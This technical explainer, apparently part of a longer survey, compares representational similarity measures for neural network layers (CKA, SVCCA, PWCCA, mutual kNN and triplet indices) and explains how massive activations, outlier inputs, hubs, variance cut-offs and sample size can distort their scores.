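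A map of CKA between all pairs of layers would therefore show a solid block of near-identical layers, starting where the model adds the massive activation and ending where it cancels it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues didn't compute CKA, but their measurements suggest that real models would show such blocks. They found that in layers 5 to 15 of Pythia 410M, averaged over 100 texts, the largest singular value of the token matrix was almost equal to the norm of the whole matrix. Nearly everything in the matrix then lies along the first token's direction, so CKA between any two of those layers should be close to 1.

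Researchers still compute CKA this way. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) calculates it over the tokens of a sequence and scores each boundary between layers by how much the layer's row of the CKA map changes:

$$\delta_l = \|M_{l+1} - M_l\|$$

M_l is the list of layer l's CKA scores with every layer. The paper treats large peaks in δ as boundaries between compartments of the model and uses them to choose layers for speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute drafts tokens for the large model to check. If the sequence includes the first token, the highest peaks may only mark where the massive activation appears and disappears.

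*xKV* (2025) interprets CKA more narrowly, taking a high score to mean that the dominant patterns across tokens are aligned, even if each token's own vectors at the two layers have a low cosine similarity. The paper uses this alignment to compress the keys and values that attention stores for each token. Transformers normally compute these from normalised hidden states, so the length of the first token's vector should matter much less there.

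### Using one vector per prompt

A first token with a very large norm need not affect CKA if each row of the matrix represents a different prompt. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 14 language models, uses the hidden state of each prompt's last token. These are usually ordinary tokens with similar norms, so no single row dominates. The exceptions are prompts that end in a token with its own massive activation, such as the first full stop in some models. Averaging the hidden states of all tokens in each prompt would bring back the first token's influence.

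Taking the same special token from every prompt causes a different problem. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) chooses which layers to fine-tune by computing CKA between each layer's input and output, assuming that a low CKA means a layer is important. For RoBERTa, it represents each text by the start token. Before the first layer, that token's vector is the same for every text, so centring turns the first layer's input matrix into zeros. The computed CKA was near 0, which made the first layer look almost as important as possible. Fine-tuning with and without that layer gave average results less than 0.2 percentage points apart, and the paper excluded the layer from then on.

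Rogue dimensions can still dominate a matrix with one row per prompt, because they are large in most tokens. To reduce their effect, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) deletes the five coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA between a model's hidden states for clean and altered text. In a model like LLaMA2-7B, whose massive activations lie in two coordinates, this would probably remove the massive activations as well. But the choice of five is arbitrary, and as with cosine similarity, deleting coordinates doesn't remove a direction spread over many of them.

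### Blocks of similar layers in image networks

Researchers first traced this problem in image networks. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets, which are image networks with residual connections, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and computed CKA between all pairs of layers. In the wider and deeper networks, many consecutive layers were very similar to each other and formed a large square on the map of CKA scores, which they called the block structure. Smaller networks also developed it when trained on less data, so it depends on a network's size relative to its training data.

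The layers inside the block shared a first principal component, which explained most of the variance in their representations. Removing that component nearly eliminated the block. But retraining the same architecture from a different random seed produced a block with little similarity to the first one, while layers outside the blocks were more alike across networks.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found that a small group of images produced the shared component. Their values along it were orders of magnitude larger than the median. The activation vectors of these "dominant datapoints" were also unusually long and pointed in similar directions. In one network the dominant images had blue backgrounds, and in an otherwise identical network with a different seed they had white backgrounds, which explains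 why the blocks differed between seeds. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, but plain white ones did not.

They then recomputed the CKA map without the most dominant 10% of the images, leaving the network unchanged. The block disappeared in all three training runs of the 164-layer network they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough to remove it.

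Changing the kernel helped only partly. Linear CKA produced the strongest blocks, because dot products grow with the length of the vectors. A cosine kernel ignores length, but the dominant images still form a tight group because their vectors point the same way. Under the RBF kernel, these images are far from all the others and from one another. All the kernels were sensitive to the dominant images. After these images were removed, the large blocks disappeared and the maps from different kernels looked much more alike.

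A cosine kernel, which scales every vector to length 1, should help more when fewer inputs are dominant. In one of the wide networks, 14 of 128 sampled images were dominant, enough to form a sizeable group even after scaling. In a 100-token text where only the first token has a massive activation, scaling makes that token one of 100 vectors of equal length.

The resemblance to language models is close, but Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks trained on small datasets and left language models to future work. A language model's dominant input is also easier to find because it is usually the first token, whereas an image network's depends on the random seed.

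### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far CKA can fall when some inputs move and the rest stay put. They take a centred set of representations X and shift all the points outside a subset S by the same distance c in the same direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the shifted set approaches

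$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\|\text{mean of } S\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2 \text{ over } X} \cdot \sqrt{D}$$

Here ρ is the fraction of points in S, and D is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the data effectively varies in:

$$D = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

As one of n points moves farther from the rest, CKA between the original and altered representations approaches roughly √D/n, if that point's original length was typical. With 10,000 inputs and D = 100, moving one input far enough would lower CKA from 1 to about 0.001.

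One test of the formula used two clusters of 10,000 points each, drawn from neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions. Moving one whole cluster away from the other leaves every distance within each cluster unchanged, but linear CKA between the original and shifted points quickly fell below 0.2, consistent with the formula's limit of about 0.11. RBF CKA fell too, except when σ was only 0.2 times the median distance. That setting doesn't work well as a general fix, because it makes CKA respond only to very local relationships. In the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues, RBF CKA with this setting found the right layer 80.6% of the time, compared with 99.3% for linear CKA.

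Real image representations behaved similarly. Davari and colleagues took the last layer before the output of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and moved one class of images away from the rest without crossing the boundaries between classes. The same linear classifier was over 90% accurate before and after the move, but CKA fell to nearly 0. Moving a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but they had to move it much further.

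They then retrained the network to produce a CKA map of their choice while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the original's. Accuracy on test images barely changed:

| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |

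They could even make the CKA map look like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. They didn't specify how the network should change its CKA score. In the version with all layers similar, they found that training had moved a group of images from one class far away from the others, much as in their theorem.

Retraining a network to hit a target CKA score doesn't show how often ordinary training produces misleading scores, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never encounter some of these changes. The experiment does show that a network's behaviour can't be inferred from its CKA map alone. The single-outlier case is also less artificial for language models than for image networks, because a massive activation moves one token very far from the rest.

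Measures that use only the order of distances limit the influence of outliers. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose the Triplet Similarity Index. For every set of three inputs A, B and C, it checks whether A is closer to B or to C in each layer. The index is the fraction of these triplets for which the result is the same in both layers. Changing one token out of 100 affects only 3% of the triplets, and Soares and colleagues prove that the index can then change by at most 0.03, however far the token moves.

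### Could the dominant component be a real property of the layer?

When one component dominates, a high CKA score still reflects something the layers share, and sometimes that is useful to know. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on each layer of their ResNets and found that accuracy improved little from layer to layer inside the block. They could also delete parts of the block with little effect on test accuracy, which wasn't true of networks without a block. Kornblith and colleagues had seen something similar in an image network eight times deeper than normal. CKA was high between the last layer and more than half of the network, and classifier accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through.

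The dominant component also reflects real features of the data, such as background colour. In language models, it can be essential to the computation. For example, zeroing LLaMA2-7B's massive activations damaged the model.

But even when the component is real, we may learn little from it about what the layers do with their inputs. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith penalized networks during training whenever the first component held more than 20% of a layer's variance. This eliminated the block without lowering accuracy, and one of the wide networks improved slightly on CIFAR-100, from 80.5% to 81.1%. In an ordinary network, the layers inside the block still apply nonlinear transformations to their inputs, so a high CKA doesn't mean that they pass everything through unchanged.

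Setting the component aside is easier to justify in language models, because replacing their massive activations with constants hardly affects performance. A token-level CKA of 0.99 may then reflect only a value that is almost the same in every text, and not how the layers represent the other tokens.

To check whether a few dominant inputs account for a high CKA score, researchers can compute it again without them, as Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith did with images. In a language model, the dominant inputs are the tokens with massive activations. If the score stays high, the similarity extends to the ordinary tokens, although a rogue dimension could still dominate the score for those tokens. Researchers can check for this by measuring the first component's share of variance again on the remaining tokens.

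## Why can SVCCA give a different picture from CKA?

SVCCA drops a layer's lowest-variance directions and weights the rest equally, while CKA weights each direction by its variance. If two layers share their high-variance directions but not their lower-variance ones, or the reverse, the two measures can give nearly opposite scores.

### How SVCCA works

SVCCA builds on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from 1936. A weighted sum of a layer's coordinates gives one number per input, and so a list of numbers across all inputs. CCA picks a weighted sum at each of two layers so that the two lists correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA then repeats this step, with each new pair of lists uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower layer has no directions left.

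Invertible linear maps don't change the CCA result because CCA can put any weight on each coordinate. If a layer shrinks a coordinate to a thousandth of its size, a weight a thousand times larger cancels the change.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, put a filter in front of CCA:

1. Centre each representation matrix and find its principal components.
2. Keep the largest components, enough to explain 99% of the variance, and drop the rest.
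3. Run CCA on the components that remain.
4. Average the canonical correlations:

$$\text{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\rho_i$$

Here c is the number of directions kept in whichever layer keeps fewer. SVCCA filters out low-variance directions because many of them are mostly noise in a trained network. In one image network, 25 directions chosen by SVCCA gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 dimensions of a layer.

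Because SVCCA divides by the smaller number of directions, it can equal 1 even when one layer holds much more information than the other. For example, if one layer has 50 directions and another has the same 50 plus 150 different ones that are just as useful, SVCCA is 1. The difference shows only in the number of directions kept at each layer.

### With enough coordinates, everything correlates

The theorem by Kornblith and colleagues, that a measure which ignores all invertible linear maps can't compare layers with as many coordinates as inputs, has a short proof. Let X and Y be two n × d representation matrices with d at least n, each with linearly independent rows. Add d − n further independent rows to each, which gives two square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′. Now define

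$$A = X'^{-1}Y'$$

Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation give XA = Y. Since A is invertible, comparing X with Y must give the same score as comparing Y with itself.

The score is inflated even when the width is smaller than the number of inputs. With 5,000 inputs, a coordinate's values across the inputs can vary in only 4,999 independent directions after centring. Two layers with 4,096 independent coordinates each must overlap in at least 3,193 dimensions, so at least 3,193 of the 4,096 canonical correlations are exactly 1. Their average is at least 0.78, even if the layers are unrelated.

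SVCCA's filter helps by reducing the number of directions compared, but the result then depends heavily on the filter. *Convergence Without Understanding* uses SVCCA to check its CKA results on 800 reasoning problems. Because all its models have more than 800 coordinates, that check would return 1 for every pair of models without the filter.

### Faint directions count as much as strong ones

Suppose two layers each have one strong direction with 80% of the variance and ten faint ones with 2% each. A 99% variance cut-off keeps all eleven. The table shows the scores when the layers share only the strong direction and when they share only the ten faint ones, assuming many inputs and no other correlation between the layers.

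| Measure | Only the strong direction shared | Only the ten faint directions shared |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| PWCCA | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Linear regression | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Linear regression here means the share of one layer's variance that a linear map from the other can predict. PWCCA is projection-weighted CCA, which Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed as a replacement for the plain average:

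$$\text{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j \rangle|$$

Here, h_i is the list of n values along the i-th canonical direction, scaled to length 1, and x_j is the list of values of coordinate j. A direction that accounts for more of the layer's original output gets more weight. If each direction in the example lies along its own coordinate, the PWCCA weights are proportional to standard deviation. Regression weights directions by variance, and CKA weights them by variance squared.

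Morcos and colleagues found evidence that the plain average of the canonical correlations mixes signal with noise. They compared a layer during training with the same layer at the end, and found that many of the correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable, while the 100 least settled quickly lost their correlation. In a synthetic test with a shared signal and unrelated noise, the plain average fell sharply as the share of noise dimensions grew. PWCCA hardly changed, and SVCCA fell less than the plain average but more than PWCCA.

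PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score. Kornblith and colleagues also point out that it isn't invariant even to rotation, because the absolute values in its formula depend on the coordinate axes.

### The cut-off can decide the score

In the earlier example where a layer adds a sentence-type coordinate s times as large as its language coordinate, CKA falls smoothly as s grows, reaching 0.11 at s = 3. SVCCA stays at 1 up to s = 9.9, because CCA finds the language coordinate whatever its size. At s = 10, the language coordinate holds just under 1% of the variance, so the filter drops it and SVCCA falls to 0.

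The filter also keeps SVCCA from being fully invariant to linear maps. Raghu and colleagues saw a small effect of this in their image networks. Batch normalisation rescales each coordinate separately, so plain CCA between its input and output would be exactly 1, but SVCCA was slightly lower because the rescaling changed which directions made up 99% of the variance.

Massive activations make the problem much worse. In the earlier 100-token text, the first token put 99.75% of the variance in one direction, so a 99% cut-off keeps only that direction. SVCCA is then a single correlation between two lists in which the first token has a huge value and the rest are near 0. This correlation will be close to 1 whatever happens to the other 99 tokens.

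A dominant direction can distort the filter even if it holds less than 99% of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured variance in Pythia-160M over 65,705 hidden states from 88 articles. The first principal component held 5% of the variance in the input embeddings, 93% after layer 4 and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it never held more than about 5%. A 99% cut-off is therefore much stricter after layer 4, where it keeps only about 85% of the variance in all other directions, than after the final normalisation, where it keeps nearly 99%.

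Researchers also define the cut-off in different ways. Raghu and colleagues refer to 99% of the variance in their main text, but the formula in their appendix sums singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. In the 100-token text, the singular-value rule would keep 97 directions instead of one if the other tokens point in unrelated directions. With only 100 inputs, two sets of 97 directions must share at least 95, so SVCCA is at least 0.98. Both rules give a score near 1, but for different reasons, and neither score reflects how the layers represent the ordinary tokens.

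Recent papers add further variants:

- *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses the official SVCCA code, with a variance threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, which removes hardly anything. It averages the canonical correlations up to a separate threshold of 0.98.
- *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) keeps a fixed 64 or 128 components, so an outlier can't reduce their number.
- *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) replaces the average with a sum of Fisher z-transformed correlations. This transformation turns 0.9 into 1.47 and 0.99 into 2.65, so nearly perfect correlations count for more. The sum also grows with the number of directions kept.

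Two published SVCCA scores are therefore hard to compare unless both papers state their cut-off and how they combine the correlations.

### Can the measures find the matching layer?

The main experimental argument for CKA over CCA is Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, which pairs each layer with its most similar counterpart from another training run. They ran it on the small image network and, using 75,804 tokens, on translation transformers with 12 sublayers. The table gives the percentage of correct matches, with the transformer's vectors taken at three points in each sublayer.

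| Measure | Image network | Transformer: after normalisation | Transformer: after learned scaling | Transformer: residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 87.0 |
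| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 98.1 |

On the image network, CCA and its variants did about as well as random guessing, or worse. This is probably partly because the early layers of such a network have far more coordinates than the late ones, and CCA scores rise with the number of coordinates. The transformer's layers all have the same number of coordinates, which removes this bias.

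For hidden states in the residual stream, plain CCA's accuracy was about 20 points higher than linear CKA's, and even SVCCA's was slightly higher. RBF CKA did best, but its accuracy ranged from 76.2% to 98.1% depending on σ.

The learned scaling step supports part of Kornblith and colleagues' argument. It multiplies each coordinate by a constant. CCA is invariant to this scaling, so its accuracy doesn't change, but linear CKA's accuracy rises from 78.6% to 95.6%. The sizes of the coordinates evidently carry information that is consistent across training runs.

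### When is it right to ignore linear maps?

The best argument for CCA comes from probing. If a layer stretches or mixes its coordinates with an invertible linear map, a new linear probe can undo the map and make the same predictions. Such a change doesn't affect what information a probe could extract.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that linear CKA and CCA can both be interpreted as measuring how well linear readouts from two layers agree. The procedure is to assign random target values to the inputs and fit the best linear readout of those targets from each layer. The agreement between the two readouts, averaged over many random targets and normalised, equals linear CKA if the fit penalises large weights, and the mean squared canonical correlation if it penalises large outputs. Reading from a low-variance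 direction takes large weights, so such directions contribute little to CKA, but CCA does not discount them.

CCA is thus better for checking whether information is present at all, and CKA for checking whether it is prominent. Neither shows what the model uses, since the model's later layers have fixed weights and can't adapt as a new probe can. SVCCA can miss even information that is present. In the middle layers of Qwen3, Holmström and colleagues could identify a token's language almost perfectly from directions with at most 2% of the variance, which are exactly the directions a 98% cut-off would discard.

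Some methods fall between the two. Williams and colleagues describe a regularised CCA with a setting α, which gives ordinary CCA at 0 and allows only rotations and reflections at 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that a similar penalty moves between CCA, linear regression and CKA, but they consider it less useful for exploration because the user has to choose its strength. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) questions whether either family of invariances is natural. Shuffling an image's pixels destroys its spatial structure but doesn't change CKA, because the shuffle is a kind of rotation.

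### What CCA has shown about transformer layers

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) used PWCCA to compare neighbouring layers in three models. The models had the same six-layer architecture and training data, but one was trained for translation, one for ordinary language modelling and one for masked language modelling, in which the model fills in hidden words. With 512 coordinates and over 100,000 tokens, the width theorem did not apply. The change from one layer to the next shrank steadily with depth in the translation model but not in the other two, so whether representations appear to settle depends on the training task. Frequent words also changed more than rare ones in the translation and ordinary language models, although in the language model this difference faded towards the top layers.

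*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) applied SVCCA, PWCCA and linear CKA to the same layers of BERT, GPT-2, XLNet, ELMo and related models. Under all three measures, neighbouring layers were more alike than distant ones, and lower layers were more alike across models than higher ones. But SVCCA and PWCCA showed less similarity between different models than CKA did. We would expect this if the models share a few strong directions but not their many weaker ones. Rogue dimensions could be among the shared directions, since many of them track punctuation or position.

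High similarity between neighbours is weak evidence under CCA too, because CCA doesn't remove the effect of the residual stream. Suppose a layer adds variation that is independent of its input, spread over the same directions in the same proportions, and r times as large. Every canonical correlation between the layer's input and output is then

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

This is the same formula as for the cosine similarity of a single token, so if layer outputs stay the same size, SVCCA and PWCCA also rise towards 1 as the residual stream grows.

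## Are nearest-neighbour measures safer?

CKA and SVCCA both describe a layer by its directions of variance, so a single very long vector can determine the score. Mutual kNN uses only which inputs are closest to each other, so a few extreme inputs have little effect on it. But its score depends on the distance metric used to find the neighbours, and it can drop sharply when researchers add more inputs, even if both layers stay the same.

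### Counting shared neighbours

For each input i, find the k other inputs closest to it at one layer, and call this set Aᵢ. Let Bᵢ be the corresponding set at the other layer. Mutual kNN is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common, averaged over all n inputs:

$$\text{mutual kNN} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|A_i \cap B_i|$$

Suppose k = 3 and one text's nearest neighbours are texts 4, 9 and 12 at the first layer and texts 9, 12 and 30 at the second. The lists share two of their three items, so this text scores 2/3.

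*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) made the measure popular by using it to compare language models with image models. CKA had shown only a very weak trend towards similarity between models. The paper argues that CKA is too strict for this purpose because it also compares distances between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) applies the same formula to two layers of one network. It reports that CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel gives similar scores, as expected, since such a kernel is close to 0 for all but the nearest pairs.

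The terminology varies. In older work, which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) summarises, two points are "mutual nearest neighbours" if each is on the other's list, which mutual kNN doesn't require. A table in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also describes the measure as intersection over union, which would divide the two shared texts in the example by the four distinct ones and give 1/2, but the paper's formula divides by k and gives 2/3.

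### Why extreme inputs have less influence

In the earlier 100-token text, the first token has length 2,000 and the others have length 10. Under Euclidean distance, the first token is too far away to appear on any other token's neighbour list. If the other 99 tokens are unrelated between two layers, mutual kNN with k = 10 is about 0.10, the chance level, whereas CKA for the same two layers was above 0.9999.

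Mutual kNN also changes little in the reverse case, where a layer stretches the first token from length 10 to 2,000 and leaves the other tokens unchanged. CKA fell to about 0.03 in this case. If the first token was typical, it was on about ten other tokens' neighbour lists before the change, and each of those lists loses one of its ten neighbours. Even if the first token's own list changes completely, mutual kNN stays at 0.98 or higher.

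Mutual kNN doesn't fit a linear map between the layers, so two unrelated layers can't get a perfect score just because they have more coordinates than there are inputs, as they can under CCA.

### The choice of distance

These examples use Euclidean distance. With cosine similarity, the rogue dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel identified can still determine which tokens count as near. In the earlier example, where one coordinate is 130 for half the tokens and 230 for the other half, even the tokens with 130 had higher cosines with the tokens with 230 than with each other. Every token's nearest neighbours would therefore all come from the half with 230.

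Euclidean distance doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a coordinate takes 20 widely separated values, each shared by 50 of 1,000 tokens. All ten nearest neighbours of a token then come from its own group of 50. If two layers share this coordinate but are otherwise unrelated, their mutual kNN score is about 10/49, or 0.20, compared with 0.01 without the coordinate.

The dot product is riskier still, because it grows with the length of the vectors. Two ordinary tokens of length 10 have a dot product of at most 100. An ordinary token and one of length 2,000 exceed that if their cosine is above 0.005, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 89.7°. If the tokens' directions are random, the long token would be the nearest neighbour of about half the others.

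Soares and colleagues took 1,000 synthetic points and a vision transformer's vectors for 10,000 images, moved 2% of the points in random directions, and compared each set with its original. Since 98% of the points had not moved, a robust measure should have stayed close to 1. As they moved those points further, mutual kNN with the dot product fell to nearly 0 on both sets, while mutual kNN with Euclidean distance stayed near 1.

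A single outlier could not have caused such a collapse, since it takes up only one of the ten places on a list. But 2% of 1,000 points is 20 outliers, and if about half of them have a positive dot product with a given point, they are enough to fill its list. A language model's first token is only one outlier in its own text, so it does limited damage there. A sample of tokens pooled from many texts contains one such token per text, and these all point in nearly the same direction. They could fill the list of any token that has even a small positive dot product with them.

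Scaling every vector to length 1 prevents this, because the dot product then equals the cosine. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) do this in *Back into Plato's Cave* before searching for neighbours, and also cap unusually large feature values. For unit-length vectors, Euclidean distance and cosine rank neighbours identically. The failure Soares and colleagues found therefore applies to dot products of unscaled vectors. They caution that Euclidean distance works well in practice but doesn't guarantee robustness.

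### Hubs and near ties

Some points, called hubs, appear on far more neighbour lists than others, even when no vector is unusually long. Each of the n points has a list of k neighbours, so a point appears on k lists on average. Because this average is fixed, hubs leave other points on few lists or none.

Hubs arise partly because distances between random points become nearly equal in high dimensions. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives how quickly this happens. A squared distance is a sum of one term per coordinate. If the terms are independent, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then the spread of distances relative to their average is about

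$$\frac{\sigma}{2\mu\sqrt{d}}$$

For points with independent standard normal coordinates in d dimensions, the standard deviation of the distances divided by their mean is 0.71/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, distances average about 90.5 with a standard deviation of only 1. A point slightly closer than usual to the centre of the data is then slightly closer to almost every other point, so it appears in many nearest-neighbour lists.

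Nearly equal distances also make the neighbour lists fragile. Among 1,000 such points, a point's tenth and eleventh nearest neighbours differ in distance by about 0.03, out of roughly 88. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that a point's list is certain to stay the same if the gap between the distances to its k-th and next neighbours is more than twice the largest change in any distance from that point. Here, that guarantee would fail if a layer changed any of those distances by more than about 0.02%. Mutual kNN can therefore fall even when the geometry has barely changed.

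Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, found that distances between hidden states in five language models were less tightly concentrated than in random data, but that all five models still had hubs. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 20 words or punctuation marks and represented each passage by its last token's hidden state at the last layer. With k = 10, they counted a passage as a hub if it was on at least 100 nearest-neighbour lists. The table gives results for passages from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code, with shares calculated from the paper's counts.

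| Model | Hubs (Euclidean) | Share of all list places | Hubs (cosine) | Share of all list places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 404 | 15% | 156 | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 292 | 12% | 201 | 6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 181 | 6% | 180 | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85 | 2% | 34 | 1% |
| OLMo-7B | 41 | 1% | 41 | 1% |

In Pythia, fewer than 1% of the passages took up 15% of the places on nearest-neighbour lists. In Mistral, one passage was on 2,723 lists under Euclidean distance. Nielsen and colleagues read examples and found that hubs, the passages that appear on many lists, tended to be neighbours of passages with unrelated meanings. They therefore recommend correcting for hubs before using nearest neighbours to compare hidden states.

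Hubs are not always a fault. To predict the next token, a model compares the hidden state with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. In each of the five models, at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations of more than 10,000 passages. These hubs were common tokens such as "the" and the comma, which are often sensible guesses. Pythia's top prediction was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time when it wasn't.

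The effect of hubs on a comparison of layers is harder to judge because these counts come from the last layer alone, but the counts do put an upper limit on it. If two layers both had Pythia's Euclidean hubs, the hubs could account for at most about 0.15 of the overlap, and only if they were on the same passages' lists at both layers. If the layers shared the hubs but their lists were otherwise unrelated, the hubs would add less than 0.001. Hubs therefore matter most when the overlap score is low or when a few hubs take up a large share of the lists.

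Image models have hubs too. In *GICDM* (2026), the least affected combination tested was ImageNet photographs represented by the image model DINOv2. With k = 5, the most frequent 1% of those images still appeared in nearest-neighbour lists more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% of images appeared in none. According to the paper, the expected ratio without hubs is slightly above two, with fewer than 1% of images on no list.

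### More inputs can lower the score

Suppose two layers both group texts into the same 100 topics, but arrange the texts within each topic in unrelated ways. With 11 texts per topic, the ten nearest neighbours of any text are the other ten on its topic, so mutual kNN with k = 10 is 1. With 1,000 texts per topic, the ten nearest neighbours depend on the arrangement within the topic, and mutual kNN falls to about 10/999, or 0.01. The layers are the same in both cases, but with the larger sample, mutual kNN measures whether they agree on distinctions within a topic.

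If k grows with the sample, the score rises again. With 1,000 texts per topic and k = 999, every list again contains exactly the other texts on the topic, so mutual kNN is 1.

Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared an image model with a language model on matched images and captions. The original evidence for convergence between such models used 1,024 pairs and k = 10, so each list covered about the nearest 1% of the sample. They extended the search to 15 million pairs:

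| Pairs to search for neighbours | k = 10 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The score stayed stable when k was n/100 instead of a fixed number. In a separate test on ImageNet photographs with long captions, fixed-k overlap fell again as the sample grew from 1 to 49 images per class. CKA held steady, as did representational similarity analysis (RSA), computed here as the rank correlation between the two models' lists of pairwise distances.

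The largest sample came from a different dataset than the smallest, so the drop may not be due to size alone. But when Koepke and colleagues enlarged their samples in the same way for two language models or two image models, the pairs stayed much more alike, so a larger sample doesn't lower every score equally. The researchers conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

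Shi and colleagues accept that the scores fall but are more cautious about why. With k fixed, adding inputs narrows each neighbourhood, so a smaller disagreement between the models can push a neighbour out of it. They therefore attribute the collapse at least partly to the change of scale, and find that overlap is nearly stable when k grows in proportion to the number of inputs. This is compatible with the conclusion about fine detail, but it means that a falling score doesn't show that two models are becoming less alike.

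Neither paper compares layers of one model, but the arithmetic is the same. With k = 10, a study of 500 texts compares the nearest 2% at each layer, while a study of 50,000 compares the nearest 0.02%. Their scores aren't comparable, and neighbourhoods could appear stable at a layer in the smaller study but still be changing there in the larger one. Researchers who keep k/n fixed can compare results across sample sizes, but they still have to choose a ratio. A large k tests whether broad groups persist, while a small k tests finer distinctions. When k = n − 1, every input's list contains all the other inputs, so the score is 1 for any two layers.

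Whether a trend appears can also depend on k. In one test, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses CKNNA, which computes a CKA-like score only from pairs that are neighbours in both representations. The tendency of better language models to resemble image models more closely was clear for small k but became less conclusive as k grew. When k covers the whole sample of 1,024, CKNNA is the same as CKA. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found a milder effect in models of molecules and materials, where CKNNA rose steadily with k but ranked the models in almost the same order. Reporting several values of k would show how much a result depends on it.

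### What neighbour lists leave out

Mutual kNN depends only on which texts are in each neighbour list. It treats the lists (a, b, c) and (c, a, b) as identical and ignores how far away the neighbours are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that any transformation that preserves the neighbour sets also preserves the score. If a layer moves two tight groups of texts from 10 apart to 1,000 apart, mutual kNN remains 1 as long as every text's neighbours stay in its own group. Shi and colleagues note that even a nonlinear change to all distances leaves the neighbour sets the same if it preserves the order of the distances, although it can lower CKA.

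Soares and colleagues construct two cases in which mutual kNN gives a perfect score despite a large change:

- **Shuffling within groups.** The inputs form two distant groups of k members each, and a layer swaps some members within one group. With k − 1 neighbours, every list contains the rest of the input's own group before and after the swap, so mutual kNN is 1. CKA also approaches 1 as the groups move further apart, because the distance between them dominates it.
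- **Moving a whole group.** The inputs form three tight groups, such as news, fiction and computer code. Code lies near news at one layer and near fiction at the next, but the members of each group stay together. Mutual kNN is 1 and so is CKNNA.

CKA does detect the second change. It is about 0.25 between the layers if the groups are the same size and news and fiction are much further apart than code is from the nearer of the two. Neighbour overlap can therefore be high even when the broad categories have been completely rearranged.

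Researchers can ignore where the groups lie if they only want to know whether a text keeps its nearest neighbours, but not if they want to know whether later layers receive the same information in the same form, because those layers' weights act on the positions themselves.

### Comparing triplets and quadruplets

The Triplet Similarity Index of Soares and colleagues checks whether input A is closer to input B or to input C at each layer, and has no k to choose. They prove that, if no two distances from an input are equal, the index is 1 exactly when mutual kNN is 1 for every k from 1 to n − 2. It therefore detects both of their constructed changes.

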